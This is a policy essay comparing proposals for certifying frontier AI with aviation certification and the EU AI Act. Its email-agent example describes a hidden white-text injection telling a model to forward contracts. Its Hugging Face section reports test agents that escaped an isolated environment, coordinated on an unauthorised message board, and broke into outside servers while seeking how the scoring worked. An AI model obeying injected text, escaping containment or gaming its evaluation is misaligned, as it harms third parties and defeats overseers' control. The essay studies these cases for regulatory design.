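For now, AI developers' safety commitments are mostly voluntary. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that companies decide how far such commitments go. They asked for mandatory audits and for the government, not the companies, to write the standards.

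The table sets the proposals side by side. The entry for the FRONTIER Act gives the size test from the July text.

| Proposal | Threshold | Who tests | Who may refuse | At what point | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador's scheme (2024) | Over 10^26 training operations | Developer; agency repeats a sample | Federal agency | Before training and before release | A change to the model; periodic tests after release |
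| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Over 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Developer; independent evaluator reviews | Agency or court, after a listed violation | Mostly after release | A risk report every six months; a system card for a materially more capable or less protected model |
| Amodei's additions (November 2026) | Advanced models, with capability limits | Government or licensed third parties; evaluators inside the company | Government | Before training, internal use and release | A model more capable than before |
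| Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | Benchmark scores | Industry-funded body | Nobody at first | Before release | A new model that reaches the benchmark level |
| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | Frontier models | CAISI and private assessors | Nobody | Before release, subject to a deadline | Each frontier release |
| Ball's certificates (2025) | None; developers opt in | Licensed private bodies | Private body may refuse a certificate, not a release | When the developer applies | Periodic audits |
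| FRONTIER Act | Over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Department, for dangerous models | Continuing assessment | Continuing assessment; yearly audits |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Private verifiers | Commerce Department regulator | Before release | Each release that needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Before internal use and before release | Each new deployment |

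### Objections and replies

Delay is the most obvious drawback of approval before release. The FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei described even Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run as "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that delayed every leading developer equally would put each at less of a competitive disadvantage than a voluntary pause does, but customers would still wait longer for new models.

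Salvador proposes that the agency do its checking in parallel with the developer's work. The requirements would be developed while the model trains, the agency would review each result as it arrives, and published guidance would spare developers from inventing a new method for every common test. This would shorten the wait at the end, but the agency would need enough specialists to follow several training runs at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's concern about CAISI's staffing is more serious here, because a slow agency with a veto can hold up a model indefinitely. There could also be too few private assessors. The commentator amuse compares the danger to a bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this risk by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes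 for Congress, examine the capacity of the assessor market every year.

Shortages of assessors would hurt new companies most, so critics complain that certification protects incumbents. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers end up writing the rules aimed at them and then keep others out. Supporters reply that the thresholds exempt small companies. Even amuse, who shares the worry about incumbents, concedes that under the July FRONTIER Act a garage laboratory would not face a federal licensing board on its first day.

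The exemption works for a start-up that stays small. A company that grows past the threshold has to find a verifier and build a compliance department just as it begins to challenge the leaders. A threshold based on spending or computing can also leave out dangerous models as training becomes cheaper. Salvador notes that a model released in late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, but it would also bring in the small companies the exemption was meant to spare. Salvador mentions subsidies for these companies as a possible remedy.

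Le Pogam also complains, in Freedom Bunker's account, that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the people who would hold a kill switch over it. Anthropic's June framework does address this. It suggests that an agency should have to apply the same standards to all models of equal capability, act only on listed violations, and defend its decisions in fast court proceedings. The company has practical reasons to care, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. But the October draft shows how far such protections can go. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would fail to enforce them against everyone.

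The FAA can refuse an aircraft certificate on its own judgement, but once it makes the required findings, the manufacturer is legally entitled to one. An official who wanted to withhold approval to punish a company for its politics would therefore have to dispute the engineering. The AI proposals mostly lack this compromise. The manufacturer's protection depends on requirements precise enough for a court to tell whether it has met them. Until AI has such requirements, legislators have to choose between an agency with wide discretion and one that must prove its case to a judge while the model stays on sale.

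Trump's main objection is that China could catch up if strict rules slowed American companies. InfoCom reports that Amodei's answer is to slow China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. He believes the American lead leaves room for more care at home. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. But Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A few weeks of review would fit within that lead, while a process as long as the FAA's would take many times longer than the lead itself. Export controls also wouldn't stop an American from downloading an uncertified Chinese open-weight model.

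Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that an uncooperative company couldn't easily game. He notes that the leading laboratories already test their models before release, and says the important question is whether a bad result has consequences. Hashim and colleagues favour the SAFE AI Act but see timing as its biggest problem, because the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

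A check before public release can also come too late. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, an autonomous agent built on the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the agent's models had not been released. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the breach that prompted it.

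## Deciding what is certified, and at what point

An aircraft certificate applies to the type design. Under the eCFR, this includes the drawings and specifications, as well as the dimensions, materials and processes that determine the aircraft's strength. An AI product has no such obvious boundary. A scheme could certify the model, the complete AI system, a particular use of it, or the way the developer works. It must also specify when to check, which could be before training, before the developer's own staff use the model, or before release.

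### Four possible units

Aviation uses all four units. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, and an engine maker's application describes how the engine works and the limits it should operate within. The aircraft's certificate covers the whole machine. Restricted-category certificates cover particular uses, such as crop spraying or aerial surveying, and the FAA drops the ordinary requirements that don't suit that use. A production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build what the FAA has approved.

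The main argument for certifying an AI model, rather than each product that uses it, is that it avoids repeated work. Thousands of products may use one model, and whatever information it contains about cultivating viruses is the same in all of them. A certifier can examine that information once, at the company that trained the model. But the result may not hold for products with different instructions, tools and filters.

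A certificate for the system covers those parts too, so it comes closest to covering what the public uses. It also requires more work, because there are far more systems than models and customers often adjust the settings themselves.

Certifying a system for a particular use lets the certifier set the standard according to how much harm an error could do. One wrong answer in a hundred is harmless in a program that suggests films but could be fatal in one that checks drug doses. This approach suits products with a single job, but a general-purpose assistant may draft a contract and then repair a water company's software, and nobody can list all its uses beforehand.

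An assessment of the developer's practices stays relevant when the developer replaces a model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach by having verifiers judge a company's safety framework. But just as a good factory can accurately build a badly designed wing, a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

### One model in two email products

Suppose a software company uses the same model in two products. One drafts email replies, which an employee reads, corrects and sends. The other is an agent that sends the replies itself and runs instructions on connected systems, such as the customer database and shared files.

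The model's certificate is based on a test in which each email contained a hidden line of white text telling the model to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. The model ignored the line 99 times out of 100. If the test was realistic and a customer receives 300 such emails in a month, the model will follow the instruction in about three of them.

The drafting product gives the customer three strange drafts, which the employee will probably delete, while the agent sends three sets of contracts outside the company before anyone looks. The model is identical and its certificate is accurate in both cases. But the certificate doesn't cover what determines the damage: which files the agent can open, whether it must ask before writing to a new address, whether a filter checks outgoing attachments, and whether the company keeps a log that would reveal the leak.

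A system certificate could cover all of these as long as they stay the same. But the customer's administrator might connect the agent to the payment system a week after buying it. The certificate would therefore have to state limits, such as "no access to payments", much as an aircraft's flight manual states its operating limitations. Separate tests of the model would still be worthwhile, because both products would contain any knowledge it has of how to build weapons.

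### Why the regulated product is hard to define

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what approval regulation needs to work. They define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as selling the product. Drug regulators can do this partly because they know that they are regulating the molecule, even more than the company that makes it.

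Frontier AI lacks a comparable unit, in their view. There is no clear measure of how risky a general-purpose system is, and critics have found the legal definitions too broad for some systems and too narrow for others. Companies further along the supply chain can retrain a model or build software around it that changes the risk, so the law has to specify when the result counts as new. A newly trained model is also hard to classify if its architecture and data are nearly the same as an old one's.

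The problem continues after approval. Regulators can combine reports from thousands of patients with the same hip implant because the implants and the patients' experiences are comparable. If an email agent leaks contracts, a regulator needs to know which other products share the fault, and that depends on whether it lies in the model or in one customer's permissions.

Responsibility is also divided between a model's developer and the company that deploys it. The deployer may make the decisions that matter most for risk, and Carpenter and Ezell consider whether it should need approval too. But it may lack the developer's expertise, money and private information about the model, and so be unable to test it as rigorously.

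Their account of medicine suggests part of an answer. Legal categories such as "new molecular entity" helped create the unit that drug regulators use. Legislators could likewise define an approved AI system as a particular set of weights with listed tools, permissions and safeguards. A company would then know when it needed approval, although reports from differently configured products would still be hard to combine.

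Carpenter and Ezell consider the definition a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and, above all, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think conditions could improve with experience, as they did in medicine, where a 1906 law gave the US government the power to remove drugs from sale, decades before it could veto them. *Certified Safe*, which cites their paper, still calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation.

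### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for their uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. None of these developers needs approval before release. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

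The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems in fields such as law enforcement, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements for risk management, data governance, human oversight and other matters. For most of these systems the provider does the assessment itself, so the outcome is a declaration rather than a certificate.

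The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026, to allow time for the technical standards. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The amendments also allow the EU to limit the Act's requirements where equivalent product safety rules already apply, such as those for medical devices or machinery (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

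Because the Act sorts systems by field and ordinary office email is not a listed field, it would treat neither email product as high-risk, although the agent can do far more damage. If a customer uses either one to screen job applicants, it falls under employment, which is listed. According to Mills, a company that repurposes a bought system for a high-risk use, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. The company that chose the new use may know little about the model inside.

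The gap is smaller when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. Under the amended Act, the AI Office supervises some of these systems, so a single authority can examine the system and the model together. National authorities still supervise those used in areas such as policing, the courts and finance.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can already get an outside certificate for how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. ISO (2023) designed it for organisations of any size and type, so a bank that only uses a chatbot can apply, and so can the chatbot's developer. The certification body DQS describes an independent two-stage audit, followed by periodic surveillance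 while the certificate lasts.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a developer's management system, not the safety of any particular model. ISO's (2025) rules for the bodies that issue it leave the certification and marking of AI products to separate standards, though a product certifier may use the management certificate to avoid repeating work. A developer that advertised its chatbot as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" would misdescribe what the auditors examined.

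The production certificate is aviation's nearest counterpart to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since both concern an organisation. But the FAA grants a production certificate for building a design it has already approved, while ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not require an approved design.

### Before training, internal use or release

Certifiers have the most evidence just before release, when they can test the finished model together with the safeguards the developer intends to use. A check before training can cover only the developer's plans, predictions and computer security, because there is no model to test yet.

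An early check might still be necessary because a model's weights could be stolen, a risk Salvador also raised. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug endangers almost nobody if it never reaches the market, whereas a model's weights can be dangerous even before release. They raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for operating large data centres. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it might notice an undeclared run, which would help with enforcement.

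Developers can use a model internally for months between training and release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how developers increasingly use unreleased models to build and monitor their successors. A faulty model could damage research code or hide inconvenient results. Employees may also have access to versions without the usual safeguards, which a malicious insider could misuse.

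### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an unreleased model helped cause harm outside the company that built it. OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) says it had left out the filters that block such behaviour in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The test ran in an isolated environment, but AI agents built on the models found a previously unknown flaw in software at the edge of that environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

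Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI at first concluded that the models were after the answers to the test, but METR, an independent evaluator, later found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have had much worse effects.

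The main driver of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out the same month, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had held weeks of talks with government officials before the wide release of its latest models, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. But those talks dealt with possible misuse of the models, and the break-in happened during the company's own test.

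The choice of unit matters here too. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. If the company is right, a certificate for the public system could have been justified but still irrelevant, because the test used a different configuration.

After the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing before deployment. A certification law that required tests for dangerous abilities would probably lead to more such tests, so it would also need rules for conducting them safely.

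Existing American laws require little at this stage. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but Transformer found no minimum standard for the measures. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety plans, but not of whether the plans are adequate. One commentator quoted in the article thought the break-in would not have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

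### Permission for test flights

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the accident was like a new airplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Aviation regulators address this danger by attaching conditions to a prototype's experimental certificate.

The eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* allows experimental certificates for purposes including research, crew training and flights to show that a design complies with the rules. The applicant must state the purpose of the experiment, the estimated time or number of flights, and the areas they will cover. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and demand any further information it needs to protect the public. For research and compliance flights, the certificate lasts up to three years and is renewable.

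Test flights may take place only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic, under the eCFR's *Flight test areas*. More generally, an experimental aircraft must stay away from densely populated areas and congested airways unless the FAA authorises otherwise, according to a rule quoted in an FAA letter. CustomsMobile's *Aircraft having experimental certificates* reproduces two other restrictions: the aircraft may fly only for the purpose on its certificate, with narrow exceptions, and it may not carry paying passengers or cargo in airline service. The FAA limits how many people could be hurt if the design turns out to be unsafe, but it does not require full proof of safety first, because the flights are partly meant to find out whether the design is safe.

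An AI regulator could issue similar permits for tests. A developer would apply to test a named model with its safeguards off, stating the test's purpose and duration, how many copies would run at once, which networks the model could reach, and who could stop the test. One permit could cover a whole programme of tests, as the FAA's certificates do, because requiring a separate application for every run would be unworkable.

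The rule about purpose would disrupt AI developers more than aircraft makers. An aircraft maker cannot run a cargo service with its prototype while it waits for approval, but AI developers routinely use unreleased models for productive work, such as writing code. A permit that covered only testing would stop this until the model passed a further check.

Tests are harder to contain for AI than for aircraft. Flying over open water keeps a failing aircraft away from most people. OpenAI relied on its isolated environment for the same purpose, but the agents found a way out. A certifier would therefore have to try to break the test environment before allowing the test, a step the FAA doesn't need for flight tests over open water.

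### Models that buyers can retrain

Release is the certifier's last good opportunity to assess a model with downloadable weights. Buyers build the model into their own systems, so there is no single system to certify. They can also retrain it, so the weights in use may soon differ from the ones the certifier examined. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that makes an informed decision about the original model but never sees the modified one. They add that the people who deploy such models often lack the compliance departments through which a regulator can observe a large company.

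A certifier could treat retraining as part of the product's normal use. Before release, it would try to remove the model's refusals and add dangerous skills, on a budget a small group could afford, and then judge the worst version it produced. Researchers are working on weights that resist such changes, but Carpenter and Ezell leave open how far these methods can solve the problem. Until the methods work reliably, the certifier could give little credit for safeguards that a buyer can remove. The same model might then be certified as an online service, where the developer controls the filters, but not as a download.

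Aviation rules also cover amateur-built aircraft. Someone who builds most of an aircraft for education or recreation can fly it under an experimental certificate, usually with no time limit. But each aircraft needs its own certificate and identification marks, and its owner must let the FAA inspect it on request. These rules are practical because an aircraft is large and has to take off where people can see it. They would be harder to apply to a retrained AI model, which is a file on someone's computer.

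The EU's rule on substantial modification has the same problem when someone retrains a model at home and shares the result under a false name.

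## Setting the standard to be met

A certification scheme needs requirements specific enough for two examiners to reach the same verdict. Examiners could disagree about what "the aircraft must be safe" means, so aviation authorities publish airworthiness codes, each of which lists specific requirements for a whole class of aircraft.

### From "safe" to a list of requirements

Large airliners in the United States must meet Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar code, CS-25. Many of the rules specify a number or a test. For example, the structure must bear 1.5 times the greatest load the manufacturer expects in service, and a full cabin of passengers must be able to get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits.

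Other rules state a result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) notes that the rules for aircraft systems work this way. The manufacturer must show that each system performs its intended function and does not create an unacceptable hazard. A rule like this can apply to equipment invented after the rule was written.

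In 2007 the FAA added special conditions to the certification basis for the Boeing 787, because the existing rules did not properly cover the aircraft's large lithium-ion batteries. The conditions dealt with overheating, runaway temperatures and escaping gases.

Authorities also publish accepted means of compliance, the methods they will accept as proof that a design meets a rule. A manufacturer may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is good enough. The FAA accepts DO-178C, a standard written by an industry committee, as a means of compliance for airborne software. Keeping the methods separate from the rules lets engineers improve them without changing the law. An AI law could likewise set the level of protection that safeguards must provide and leave the test procedure to a technical document that specialists revise every few months.

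### How often a system may fail

Every system can fail, so the authorities limit the probability of each failure according to how much harm it could do. The table below gives the approximate limits for large aircraft. Its last column gives the software level that normally applies when a software error could cause the failure.

| Worst effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
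|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

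A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Even a fault expected only once in a billion flight hours must not be able to cause a catastrophe on its own.

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from accident records. When officials calculated it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The officials assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

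Frontier AI has no such accident record to calculate from, and aviation's unit of risk, the flight hour, is also hard to apply to it. An hour of flight exposes a limited number of people to danger, but an AI service might handle a billion messages a day, so if one message in a billion led to a catastrophe, there would be about one a day.

### What DO-178C asks of software

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will fail from the record of similar parts. Software does not wear out, but a coding error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. The authorities therefore set no failure probability for the code, and tests could not practically demonstrate one as low as one in a billion. Instead, the more severe the possible failure, the more rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the code.

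DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check more of the work.

Many of the objectives concern traceability, the ability to follow each requirement through to the code and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes four layers at level A: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Suppose a system must warn the crew if the landing gear is still up below 500 feet. The manufacturer must be able to identify the lines of code that do this and the tests that check them. If an inspector finds another line that turns off the warning at night, the manufacturer must say which requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement counts against the manufacturer even if it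 works correctly.

The manufacturer must also show how much of the code its tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, so that the landing-gear program gives the warning in some tests and withholds it in others. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision, such as the height or the position of the gear, can change the outcome by itself.

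### Why the method fails for neural networks

In a neural network, the type of model behind most AI systems today, training sets the weights, and no engineer chooses them individually. An engineer who requires a camera system to recognise a runway in light rain cannot work out from that requirement what any individual weight should be. According to the FAA, the trained algorithm takes the place of the lower-level requirements, which breaks the link to the higher-level ones. An inspector can confirm that the aircraft's computer runs the network exactly as trained, but not that each part of the network serves a purpose someone wrote down.

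Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Testing with a single photograph of a runway could therefore reach 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about how the system handles fog.

The FAA and NASA are studying an alternative based on arguments that a system has three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs. Correctness means that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system not needed for that behaviour does no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Innocuity would be even harder to show for a general-purpose model, because most of what the model can do is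 irrelevant to any one product.

### How aviation limits what a trained system can do

Regulators have responded mainly by restricting the systems they will consider. An applicant must define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the trained component will operate. For a runway camera, this might include the range of distances, the weather and the time of day. The applicant can then collect data from across that domain and test the component on examples left out of its training data.

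EASA calls the resulting evidence learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it adds a second cycle to ordinary development, in which the applicant checks the data, the training and the trained model. The data must be accurate, correctly labelled and representative. The applicant must also give a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than on the test data. Finally, the applicant must record how it produced each version of the network, so that investigators can trace a fault to a bad batch of images.

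The model must also stop learning before the manufacturer installs it. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It gives learning AI a lower priority because nobody can examine each version in advance. Britain's military aviation regulator likewise recommends fixed models in a defined domain for early applications (MAA, 2025). A manufacturer may collect data while the system is in use and train a better version, but the new version needs its own safety checks.

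Conventional software can provide a further safeguard. EASA's 2024 concept paper suggests monitoring the network's output and switching to a traditional backup system if something goes wrong. The monitor and the backup can go through ordinary certification, even though the network cannot.

ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft, is an unusually complete example. It looks up its advice in precomputed tables. The raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store nearly the same advice in much less space, but a single wrong answer could steer two aircraft toward each other.

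Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, solved this for two simplified versions of the system. They compared the network with the original table at every point on a grid of possible encounters and stored each wrong answer's correction in a small table. In flight, the computer checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Their best networks got at least 97% of the answers right, and the combined system matched the original table at every point. It took up almost a thousand times less space than the original for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times less for vertical ones. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones, so the method remains unproven at full scale.

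The method works because the original table contains the right answer for every case. A general assistant, whose users may ask it anything, has no such table.

Conventional software can still limit some of an AI model's actions. The email agent described earlier could send its messages through an ordinary program that blocks attachments to any address outside an approved list. A certifier could examine that program with established methods, whatever the model writes. But no simple program can reliably determine whether an answer about viruses would help a student or a terrorist.

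### The state of the aviation rules in late 2026

EASA set out to write general guidance before approving applications. It classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 shares tasks with a person, and Level 3 can operate with little or no human intervention. The level does not indicate how severe a failure would be, because even a system that only gives advice could contribute to a crash.

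The 2024 concept paper covered the first two levels. On June 3, 2026, EASA published a proposed new issue that also covers Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Comments closed on August 12 (EASA, 2026). According to mefby's blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft admits large language models under strict limits but treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what anyone can currently certify.

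The guidance is not binding. EASA began formal rulemaking on November 10, 2025, by proposing detailed specifications that would also apply the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. A second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). EASA's (2026) summary of its work for a September conference lists only the first proposal.

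Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have had a joint committee since 2019. It is writing a shared technical standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, that is meant to do for machine learning some of what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, for software up to level C, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). The slides listed June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026.

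The FAA started with individual projects and intends to draw general guidance from them. A company that wants to use a neural network negotiates with the agency, in an issue paper, what evidence it must provide. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expected shared methods for highly critical systems to be possible within three to five years, but it gave no date for formal advisory circulars.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one of the first projects. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company chose a function at level D because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

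In this public record, a regulator has agreed to a method for a neural network at level D but no higher. EASA has said it will initially accept nothing above level C, and it expected its first approvals by the end of 2025. Christensen and colleagues cite research demonstrations up to level C, including a system that recognises runway signs. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a level A system, but the study did not lead to an approved product.

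Aviation has no accepted method for certifying a neural network whose failure could destroy an airliner, so aircraft certification does not prove that regulators already know how to certify critical AI.

### The companies' own thresholds

A certifier of frontier models could begin with the developers' own safety frameworks. Most of these define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A typical threshold in biology is the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. As in aviation, greater danger calls for stricter precautions. But words such as "significantly" are vague, so the developer decides when its model has reached the threshold.

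*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54%.

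| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

The most important weakness for a certifier is how companies define acceptable risk. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and under several, it judges risk partly by what competitors do, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

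The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The assessment also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. All of its authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers, and one was also lead author on the risk management proposal behind the criteria. Another group might weight the criteria differently, but the finding about vague thresholds does not depend much on the weights. Stelling and colleagues also published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so others can check the scores.

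Legislators have started to give AI companies' own frameworks legal weight. Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the AI Office. The code calls for measurable risk tiers, but each company sets its own. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Being held to promises they write themselves gives companies a reason to keep those promises vague. An aircraft manufacturer cannot do this, because the aviation authority writes the airworthiness code.

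A certifier could make the biology threshold more precise. It might recruit people with undergraduate training, give half of them the model and half only a search engine, and ask both groups to plan a harmless project that requires similar skills. The model would pass if its users completed at most 5% more of the steps correctly than the search-engine group. Somebody would still have to choose the 5%, as aviation officials once chose 100 as the number of catastrophic failures, but with much less experience to base it on.

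### A statistical limit

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool would then estimate whether a product stays within that limit, without needing access to the model's weights.

A car's braking system, for example, must recognise pedestrians in photographs. The tool makes many slightly altered copies of one photograph and records the network's confidence in its highest-rated wrong answer for each copy. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them if they don't. It then uses the curve to calculate how often the network's confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set level. The tool repeats this for a random sample of photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

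The bell curve lets the tool estimate the probability of failures far rarer than any it has observed. Suppose the wrong answers have an average score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. The failure threshold is then six standard deviations above the average, and the curve gives a score that high a probability of about one in a billion. A few thousand copies could produce this estimate even if none came close to failing. If extreme scores are more common than the curve predicts, the true failure rate could be thousands of times higher than the estimate.

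On small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while exact calculation took hours. According to the paper, the scores do not always fit a normal distribution, and language models are among the exceptions. The tool covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks.

That exclusion matters most for frontier models. If one wording in a million gets past a model's refusals, its random failure rate looks tiny, but an attacker can search for that wording and share it. Even harmless variation causes trouble. In research the paper cites, small changes to the format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%. A statistical limit is better suited to a product with one task and a clear right answer, such as the braking system.

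### Are aviation's specifications complete?

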